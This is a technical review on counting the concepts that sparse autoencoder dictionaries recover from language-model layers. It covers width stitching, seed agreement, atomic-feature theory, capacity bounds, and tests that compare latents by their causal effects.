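The main experiments use eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper classifies them by decoder direction. It calls a latent from the wider of two dictionaries novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower one is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 are novel relative to the narrowest. One of them fires on "make sure". Its nearest counterparts have cosine similarities with it of only 0.30 to 0.35, and concern words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect".

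The threshold predicts fairly well whether inserting a latent will lower the error. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask inserted the 1,536 latents one at a time. The error fell for 628 of the 657 novel latents, but also for 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, so the threshold predicted the direction of the change in about 80% of cases. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper uses 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

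A dictionary of 768 latents is unsurprisingly incomplete, but a count depends on whether novel latents become rarer as dictionaries get wider. Bussmann and Leask built a pool of latents that helps answer this. They started with the narrowest dictionary, went through the wider ones in order, and added each latent whose cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. The last column of the table is calculated from their pool sizes.

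| Widest dictionary included | Latents examined in total | Latents in the pool | Share of newly examined latents that entered the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 768 | – |
| 1,536 | 2,304 | 1,425 | 43% |
| 12,288 | 23,808 | 10,485 | 42% |
| 49,152 | 97,536 | 40,214 | 40% |

The share hardly falls, so there is no sign that GPT-2 small runs out of new directions by a width of 49,152. The pool's size, 40,214, is not a count of distinct concepts, because Bussmann and Leask compared each latent with the pool but not with others from its own dictionary, so two similar latents from one dictionary could both enter it. A finer version of an old latent can also fall below the threshold and be counted as new, as some of the golden retriever latents were.

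### Latents that combine other latents

Some reconstruction latents resemble several latents in the narrower dictionary instead of one. The stitching paper explains this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two to reconstruct a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, and neither contains duplicates.

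No merge rule based on cosines can turn the nine latents back into the six. Two combinations have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a colour or a shape, and 0 if they share neither. At any threshold above 0.5, the count is nine. At 0.5, single linkage returns one family, because a chain of shared colours and shapes connects all the combinations. Complete linkage returns three to five, depending on how the software breaks ties.

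To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the paper trains a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, in place of activations. This meta-autoencoder rewrites each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". One with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, uses about four per direction on average. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's meta-latents include ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

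The meta-latents account for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the dictionary's directions share parts. When GPT-4o mini was given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the latent's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar width, which suggests that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrow ones contain.

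This undermines the idea of a single correct level of detail, since one can describe the same activations with a few thousand general parts or with tens of thousands of combinations. It does not show that the general parts are the real concepts, because the other 45% of the variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-autoencoder also does not provide a count of parts, because the researchers chose the number 2,304 in advance.

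Combinations also complicate the pooled count. If a latent is an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular parts, its cosine with each part is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. A mixture of three or more familiar parts would therefore enter the pool as novel. There are over a trillion ways to choose four parts from 2,304, so wider dictionaries would not run out of mixtures.

### Agreement between training runs

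The random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights, unlike its width, should not affect the count. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They call a latent shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

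They then trained seven more dictionaries. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents have good labels. One label, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, predicts its latent's firing with a score of 0.87. The closest latent in another run has a similarity of only 0.10, and its label is about characters embedded in longer words. A count from that other run alone would probably miss the concept of abbreviated country names in these citations.

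Other dictionaries agree more closely.

| Source | Dictionaries | Matching rule | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Llama 3 8B, 131K latents | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Pythia-160M, 33K latents | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, GPT-2, 16K latents | Decoder only | 75% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | Standard, GPT-2, equal widths | Decoder only | 94% |

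Part of the spread comes from the matching rules and part from the design of the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on the same layer of GPT-2. With about 60 latents active per token, 9.8% of TopK latents reappeared in almost no other run, compared with 0.3% for the standard design. The standard design explained 83% of the variance, and TopK explained 89%. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to the freedom that separate encoders and decoders allow, and its modified training makes both designs more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they widened the dictionaries or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training.

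A dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. But under a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, only 29% of its latents matched latents in the reference, and only 2% did when the dictionary was trained on 5 million tokens.

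Agreement is necessary for a reliable count but does not prove that the count is right. Two runs with the same seed, data and settings would agree perfectly, whatever they had learned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for the whole Gemma Scope suite, so similarities between its dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting point.

### Pooling runs and removing duplicates

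If every run misses some concepts, one could combine many runs and merge the duplicates. Paulo and Belrose's results show how this total would grow. Suppose each run adds only the latents with no counterpart in any earlier run. The first run adds all its latents, the second adds 58% of its own, and the ninth adds about 35%. The shares for the third to eighth runs lie in between, so nine runs would give 4.0 to 5.4 times the width of one dictionary, or about 132,000 to 177,000 latents.

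The total would probably keep growing as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of unmatched latents falls slowly with more runs, and that a power law plus a constant fits the decline much better than a power law alone. If the share never falls below that constant, every further run adds at least that share of its latents to the total, which therefore has no upper limit. A fit to at most nine runs is weak evidence about what a hundredth run would add, but nothing in the data suggests that the total levels off.

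A small share of the latents in each dictionary could account for most of this growth. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents and estimated how often each latent reappears in the other runs. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. If each latent has at most one match per run, an unstable latent and its matches form a family that spans at most five runs. The 1,600 or so unstable latents in each dictionary would then form at least 30,000 families across the 96 runs, while the stable ones would form about 8,600.

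Unstable latents matter less to the model's computation than stable ones. They fire less than half as often, and removing four times as many of them still damages reconstruction and next-token prediction far less. More training reduces their share, but it levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

The directions of unstable latents lie mostly in a limited region of the activation space, and the main axes of that region in one run fit the unstable latents of other runs almost equally well, so these latents are not just noise. The region seems to be the same across runs, but each run divides it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared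 only about a quarter of the time.

In such a region, the pooled count depends on how many directions fit there. A plane has room for at most seven directions that a threshold of 0.7 would keep apart, so the 20 features in the plane would count as seven at most, however many runs we pool. A region with hundreds of dimensions has room for vastly more directions than any dictionary has latents, so the same procedure could count far too many features there.

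### The theory of atomic features

Dictionaries could disagree even if the model has a definite set of concepts, because each might recover only part of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop this idea mathematically. They assume that a model represents each input $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions $a_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

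Here $M$ is the number of atomic features, or atoms, and at most $K$ of the weights $z_i(x)$ are positive for each input $x$. The directions must also differ enough that the vector $f(x)$ determines which atoms are present.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which this description is unique. If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with enough variation in the atoms' relative strengths, then no other dictionary of this kind can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer active latents per input, and one with fewer latents overall must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

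This resolves the coloured shapes example. A single "blue square" latent works only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If a faint blue could accompany a strong square, that latent would reconstruct the input badly, and the six separate latents would do better. Whether a model has one correct level of detail therefore depends partly on how freely its features vary. But the theorem does not help with merging duplicates, because its conditions exclude dictionaries that contain near-copies.

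Real dictionaries are presumably much narrower than $M$. According to a second theorem, the recovery principle, a narrow dictionary with a suitable number of active latents recovers the most common atoms, and wider dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequencies of atoms follow a power law with exponent 2, making a dictionary 100 times wider guarantees only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than guaranteed.

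Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Their dictionaries have between 512 and 131,072 latents.

- **Latents in narrow dictionaries should persist in all wider ones.** About 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match, at a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five wider dictionaries.
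- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for features common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, a standard way to find the main axes of data, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- **Wide enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** The researchers tested word prefixes, places and biological species. On average, dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level best.

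The third prediction implies that feature splitting can reverse. In the 512-latent dictionary for the Gemini model, one latent fires on most inputs that begin with "a", including 96% of those that begin with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fires on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and a more specific latent fires on most of the rest. At 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent fires on 95% of the "ab" inputs, alongside a separate latent for "ab". The drop at 2,048 latents disappeared when the researchers allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active latents as the widest. This suggests that much of the splitting is caused by too strict a limit on active latents, not just by width.

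Atoms in this theory do not have to be the smallest possible concepts. The widest Gemini dictionary has separate latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, and all three would count as atoms. A merge rule that treated hash browns as a fragment of potatoes and joined the two would make the count too low.

### How far persistence can support a count

The 70% result is good evidence that narrow dictionaries learn something reproducible, but 70% of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, only 2.2% of the widest dictionary. The result is also compatible with the novel latents that kept appearing in stitching, since a wide dictionary can keep most of a narrow one's latents and still consist mainly of new ones.

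Peng and colleagues break the latents of narrow dictionaries into parts, using the latents of the 131,072-latent dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. They say that the true number of atoms is unknown and probably very large, so many of these stand-ins could be mixtures that a still wider dictionary would separate. The tests used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and they suggest trying residual streams next.

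The theory guarantees recovery only for common atoms, so it is compatible with much of the disagreement between seeds. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine runs tended to be the ones that fired most often. But the limited guarantee also makes the theory harder to refute with seed comparisons, and it means that persistence provides little evidence about rare concepts.

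The number of latents that recur across runs may not be a reliable minimum for the number of atoms. Recurring latents do seem to depend on what the model has learned, since the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. But a latent can also recur because every run has the same training objective. If sparsity favours a mixture such as "blue square", it may do so in every run.

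### How many features a layer could store

If the model could hold only a few thousand features, that would limit the count. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how many features fit into an activation of $d$ numbers. It requires that a linear readout, a dot product with a fixed vector, recovers each feature's strength to within an error $\epsilon$ whenever at most $k$ features are active. For $m$ features and a fixed $\epsilon$, $d$ must be at least of the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$, and of the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with $d$.

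The proof that so many features fit uses random directions. Reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the cosine between their directions. If $k$ features are active and every cosine is below $\epsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\epsilon$. The proof guarantees at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/4k^2}$ such directions. An error of 0.5 is just small enough to tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present, so for Gemma 2 2B, with $d = 2{,}304$, the guarantee is at least $e^{144/k^2}$ directions.

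| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | about 8.9 million |
| 5 | about 317 |

The last figure is lower than the 2,304 features that would fit in perpendicular directions with no interference. Over 40 latents fire on an average token in the 16K Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12, so the guarantee is useless for a realistic number of active features. The real capacity is probably much higher, because the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up.

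Even if we knew a layer's exact capacity, we would not know how many features the model has. A layer with room for 10¹⁵ features might store 10,000, depending on what the model learned in training. A capacity limit could only rule out counts above it, and Garg and colleagues' limit contains an unspecified constant, so it does not yet rule out any count from an existing suite.

Their analysis also bears on merging features by direction. They construct features whose directions all share a large common part, while the readout vectors are nearly perpendicular to that part. Each feature remains readable, although any two directions can have a cosine close to 1. If a model stored features this way, a rule that merges features by direction would return a single family at any usual threshold, however many features the layer stored. However, this arrangement requires long vectors. If all the directions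 and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readout error is small, different features must be nearly perpendicular.

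## Comparing labels with causal effects

A model can in principle distinguish two features whose directions nearly coincide, so decoder directions are not enough to determine which latents later layers process in the same way. A more direct test is to intervene on each latent and observe what changes in the model. On this view, two latents represent the same concept if they have the same causal role, whatever their labels.

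### Effect vectors

Researchers intervene on latents in two main ways. Removal subtracts a latent's contribution, $f_j(x)\,d_j$, from the activation on a token where the latent fires. Injection adds a fixed amount of the latent's decoder direction, $d_j$, to the activation, whether or not the latent fires. Either way, they then run the rest of the model and record how much each vocabulary token's score changes. These changes form the latent's effect vector, $e_j(x)$, for context $x$.

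Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity score for the effects of removing latents $j$ and $k$:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[e_j(x)\cdot e_k(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_j(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|e_k(x)\|^2}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over contexts. The score is 1 if the two effects are always the same, apart from a constant scale, and −1 if they are always opposite.

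This definition has an awkward consequence for counting. Removing a latent changes nothing on a token where it does not fire, so two latents that never fire together score zero even if they write the same vector. More generally, suppose later layers respond to small changes in the same linear way in every context, and let the matrix $J$ turn a change in the activation into a change in the output scores. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the score is then a product:

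$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

The first factor, $\rho$, is the cosine between the two firing patterns, so the score cannot exceed it. Injection avoids this limit because it applies both directions in the same contexts, which leaves only the second factor. Latents that write the same vector on different tokens can therefore look unrelated under removal but identical under injection.

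The second factor can differ greatly from the decoder cosine. Perpendicular directions have identical effects if $J$ maps them to the same vector, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. Suppose 95% of each direction's squared length comes from a common part that $J$ maps to zero, and the remaining parts point in opposite directions. The decoder cosine is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but one latent raises every score that the other lowers.

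One can also record effects as changes in latents, which are easier to read than changes in output scores. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) did this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* for all 16,384 latents of a layer 12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they injected its direction while the model wrote 896 short texts, ran the texts back through the model, and measured the change in every latent's average activation.

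These raw vectors need correction before anyone compares them. In the one example Chalnev and colleagues print, the largest change is in a latent that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. This change accounts for 72% of the sum of squares of the ten largest changes. If most injections raise this latent by a similar amount, the effect vectors of unrelated latents will have cosines of around 0.7. Subtracting the average effect over all latents from each vector would help, much as subtracting the mean similarity helps with labels.

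### Where labels and effects agree

Crossing labels with effects gives four cases.

| | Similar effects | Different effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar labels** | Duplicates, which any rule should merge | For example, one latent detects a concept and another makes the model write about it |
| **Different labels** | Latents that write much the same thing in different contexts | Distinct concepts, which any rule should keep apart |

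Similar labels and similar effects go together in at least one setting. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for four language models, so each latent has a counterpart in every model. For 88 of 90 latents, labels written separately from each model's own text all named the same concept. The paper also injected 280 latents into each model and compared the 30 tokens that each one promoted most. A latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma 3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3, so comparing the effects token by token would understate their agreement. Latents for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

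This is weak evidence about duplicates because it compares each latent with its counterpart. Two latents in one dictionary that share a label may well agree less often.

Unrelated latents usually have clearly different effects on a given token. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) picked latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "mistrust". Removing such a latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable latent that fired at the same position but had no coherent token group produced a median change of 0.02 to 0.13.

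For latents with a coherent token group, the list of promoted tokens can therefore substitute for an effect vector, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication without running the model. But only about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models met Liu and Deng's criteria, so this method would leave most of a dictionary uncompared.

### Different labels with the same effect

Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" have different labels but apparently the same effect. Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21. Both latents belong to a TopK dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

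To compare the effects of the two directions, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 prompts that break off where a noun should follow, such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate". They dropped two prompts on which the possessive latent already fired. They injected each direction separately at the last token of each remaining prompt, scaled to 5% of the typical activation's length, and measured the change in the score for "aim" as the next word. The two directions raised this score by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and in 15 and 16 of the 18 prompts, respectively.

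The effect vectors, with one entry per prompt, had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Two control latents with nearly perpendicular directions but similar firing rates raised the score by 0.47 less on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60).

The cosine of 0.943 is limited evidence of a shared effect, because these vectors cover a single word. Any two directions that raise the score for "aim" in most prompts will have a high cosine. If the 18 changes for each direction varied independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of half that average, the expected cosine would be about 0.8. Zhang and Wang also chose "aim" after an exploratory search, and both articles and possessives normally introduce a noun. The comparison with the controls is better evidence that the two latents write something in common. Showing that they have the same effect overall would require comparing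 the changes for the whole vocabulary, on prompts where different words fit.

For this pair, removal would give almost the opposite result from injection, because the two latents fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. If each latent always fired at the same strength, the cosine between their firing patterns would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57}$, or about 0.05, and under the linear approximation their similarity under removal could not exceed this. A merge rule based on removal would keep the two latents separate, while one based on injection would probably merge them.

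Injection seems better than removal for counting concepts because it isolates what a latent writes, while removal similarity mostly repeats what firing patterns already show. But injection doesn't account for when a latent fires, and the model may depend on that. The result would be a count of distinct effects on later layers, so the "article" and "possessive" latents would count as one because they have the same effect in different contexts.

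### Latents that detect and latents that promote

A label usually describes the text on which a latent fires. The latent might detect a concept in the input, make the model write about it, or both, so two latents with the same label can have different effects. Chalnev and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the names of months. Injecting its direction makes the model write the digits of years, because the latent fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". A latent that makes the model write "January" could easily have the same label.

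Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

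$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without it.

In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 8 latent for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately does not make the model write "primary". Amplifying it strongly makes the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its direction promotes "hair". Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

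These roles depend strongly on layer depth. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Latents in between mostly scored low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both.

The output score also predicts which latents are useful for steering. Steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of a latent's promoted tokens when latents were not selected, and 1.1 to 1.4 when latents had output scores of at least 0.9. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steering from 0 to 2, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. These are gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered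 runs. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with lower scores that AxBench's developers had reported. The filtered averages exclude every concept whose latent failed the filter.

The input score may not work as well for other models. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, so a latent that detects a word can also have a decoder direction that promotes it. Llama 3.1 8B uses two different matrices, and Liu and Deng found that its early latents have encoder directions that clearly match particular input tokens but decoder directions that promote almost no coherent groups. Many detectors in Llama would therefore probably have low input scores.

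None of this work compares pairs of latents that have the same label, so it does not show how often such pairs have different effects. Since the roles mostly vary with depth, the risk of merging latents with different effects seems greatest when a merge rule pools latents from many layers, as in McCann's corpus. Whether merging a detector with a promoter is a mistake depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether the model represents deception could accept one entry for both, but someone trying to suppress deceptive output needs to know which latent detects deception and which promotes it.

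### Good labels and useful effects

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested a version of the claim that latents with accurate labels have clear effects. For 90 dictionaries from three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, they compared an interpretability score, based on how well labels predict firing, with a steering score from AxBench. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

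The association between interpretability and steering was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, and disappeared among those with 520 or more. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next word. These latents steered the model 53% better on average than latents selected by output score, but among them the association with interpretability fell to about zero.

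These correlations compare dictionaries, not individual latents, so they do not directly measure how well a latent's label predicts that latent's effect. Still, they suggest that keeping only latents with high-scoring labels before counting would not reliably keep the latents with the clearest effects.

Similar directions may be a better guide to similar effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from the idea that feature splitting spreads a concept over several latents, only some of which stand out statistically. Existing methods steer with the latents that respond most differently to good and bad examples of a behaviour. Liu and colleagues replaced some of the lower-ranked ones with neighbours of the top-ranked ones, chosen and weighted by cosine similarity. They tested this with four existing methods on two models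 and three tasks, including making text less toxic.

The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the gains were small, averaging 1.4 percentage points and reaching 4.5 at most. The neighbours evidently contribute to the same behaviour, but this is not evidence that they are interchangeable with the latents they resemble. A neighbour could help because it has the same effect as the first latent or because it adds something the first latent lacks. Distinguishing these explanations would require replacing a latent with its neighbour instead of using both.

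### Whether a latent has one causal role

Comparing causal roles is simplest if each latent has only one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each latent in up to 64 contexts where it fires and examined the resulting effect vectors. If a latent always does the same thing, its effect vectors should all point in the same direction.

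They studied two groups of latents. The first consistently fires in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. The second helps the model recall which country a city is in. The table gives totals across the three dictionaries and leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts. A latent that is active in several prompt-dependent tasks counts once for each task.

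| Shape of the effects | Prompt-dependent tasks | Countries of cities |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite directions or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse or no clear shape | 233 | 8,549 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 0.2% of the latents for countries have effects in one consistent direction, and 19% have effects that lie within a few dimensions. A latent with diffuse effects can still be important. In one dictionary, removing nine latents together lowered accuracy on a prompt-dependent task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

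Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects to the tasks. A latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the scores of different words, even though it performs the same operation each time. The measurement may also add to the diffuseness, because it scales every effect to the same length, so a context where removing the latent barely matters counts as much as one where it matters a great deal. The study covers one layer of one model, and its thresholds for a clear shape are partly a matter of convention.

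These results count against summarising each latent by one average effect vector. Two copying latents could do the same thing in every prompt, but their averages over different samples of prompts would differ. It is safer to inject both directions into the same contexts and compare the effects one context at a time, as Zhang and Wang did for the word "aim". This comparison can show that two latents have the same role even if the direction of their effect varies between contexts.

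A latent can also match a feature's direction without having any causal role. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained dictionaries of 128 latents on the model and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. A common standard counts a feature as recovered if this similarity is at least 0.9. Bal also presented each feature on its own 500 times and checked whether the matched latent fired. If it never did, removing it could not change anything, so Bal calls the match causally inert.

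In a good dictionary, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but 2 of the matches were inert. In a deliberately poor one, 17 of the 22 matches were inert. That is 77% of all matches, not 77% of the features that passed the test, as Bal's abstract says, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing. After Bal made the training fully reproducible and ran it again, the good dictionary still had 2 inert matches out of 22, and the poor one had 3 among the 18 that passed.

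The two inert matches in the good dictionary have cosines above 0.999. They occur because the toy model stores some features as pairs with opposite directions, and the dictionary has one latent for both. The latent fires whenever one feature of the pair is present but never for the other, because its activation can't be negative. Pushing the model's activation backwards along the latent's direction does produce the second feature, so the latent can be used to steer that feature but not to detect it.

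When counting concepts, one latent can therefore represent two concepts while its firing reveals only one. No merge rule can recover the second concept, because merging only reduces the number of latents. It is unclear how common this is in language models. Bal checked 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 small and found matches for only 7, one of which was inert.

### Which families would survive substitution

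If the members of a concept family have the same causal role, replacing one with another should not change what the model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* comes close to testing this. It swaps similar latents between a narrow and a wide dictionary, removing the old ones to avoid adding the same information twice. Sometimes one latent has to be replaced with two. But these swaps are between dictionaries, not within one, and the paper judges them by reconstruction error instead of the model's behaviour.

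The definition of a causal role implies a stricter test within one dictionary:

1. Choose a representative for each family, such as the member with the highest average cosine to the others.
2. Wherever another member $j$ fires, replace its contribution $f_j(x)\,d_j$ with $f_j(x)\,d_r$, where $d_r$ is the representative's direction.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from those it gives with the unmodified reconstruction. Call the average change $D_{\text{sub}}$.
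4. Remove the member's contribution altogether and measure the change again. Call this $D_{\text{rem}}$.

The share of the member's effect that survives substitution is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sub}}}{D_{\text{rem}}}$$

If $R$ is close to 1, the representative is a good substitute for the member. If $R$ is zero or negative, removing the member would work at least as well as substituting the representative. Without dividing by $D_{\text{rem}}$, any substitution for a rare or weak latent would look harmless, because such a latent has little effect on the average prediction. Substituting the direction of a random latent would provide a baseline.

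This test is demanding. If the two directions have length 1 and cosine $c$, substitution changes the activation by a vector of squared length $2f_j^2(1-c)$, while removal changes it by one of squared length $f_j^2$. Multiplying the representative by $c$ gives the smallest possible squared error, $f_j^2(1-c^2)$.

| Cosine with the representative | Error as a share of removal, full strength | Error as a share of removal, best strength |
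|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |

At the common threshold of 0.7, substitution avoids less than half of the error that removal would cause. At 0.5, substitution at full strength is no better than removal. Substitution can be even worse in families built with single linkage, because some members may be nearly perpendicular to the representative.

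These figures describe the activation, and the model's behaviour could change by much more or much less. Even a family with moderate cosines will pass if later layers don't use the part in which its directions differ, but it should fail if they do. The article and possessive latents might pass for this reason, although the results for "aim" are too narrow to tell. The latents for "they" and for "he" and "she" have a slightly higher cosine, 0.76, but giving "she" the direction for "they" might make the model continue with "are" instead of "is". The test text has to include sentences where this could happen, since an average over ordinary text could hide the error.

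One representative is less likely to be enough for a large family. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also grouped the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using a different clustering method than for Mistral-7B. The median ratio of latents to axes was 2.18, so a cluster of ten latents at that ratio would need four or five axes. A single direction would lose most of the differences among those latents. If each family were allowed several representatives, the number of representatives would be a better count of what the model distinguishes than the number of families.

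Replacing one member at a time is also not enough to validate a total. Suppose a merge rule sorts 10,000 live latents into 7,000 families. Each of the 3,000 substitutions might change the predictions only slightly, but all 3,000 together might change them a lot. Testing whether 7,000 directions suffice therefore requires making every substitution at once.

Even then, the test covers only what latents write, because each member still fires on its own tokens and at its own strength. Latents that pass could still detect different things, as the latents for "the" and "whose" do. The test also needs another threshold, a minimum value of $R$. Splitting every family that fails, and repeating this for several minimums, would produce a curve of counts against the change in behaviour one is willing to accept.
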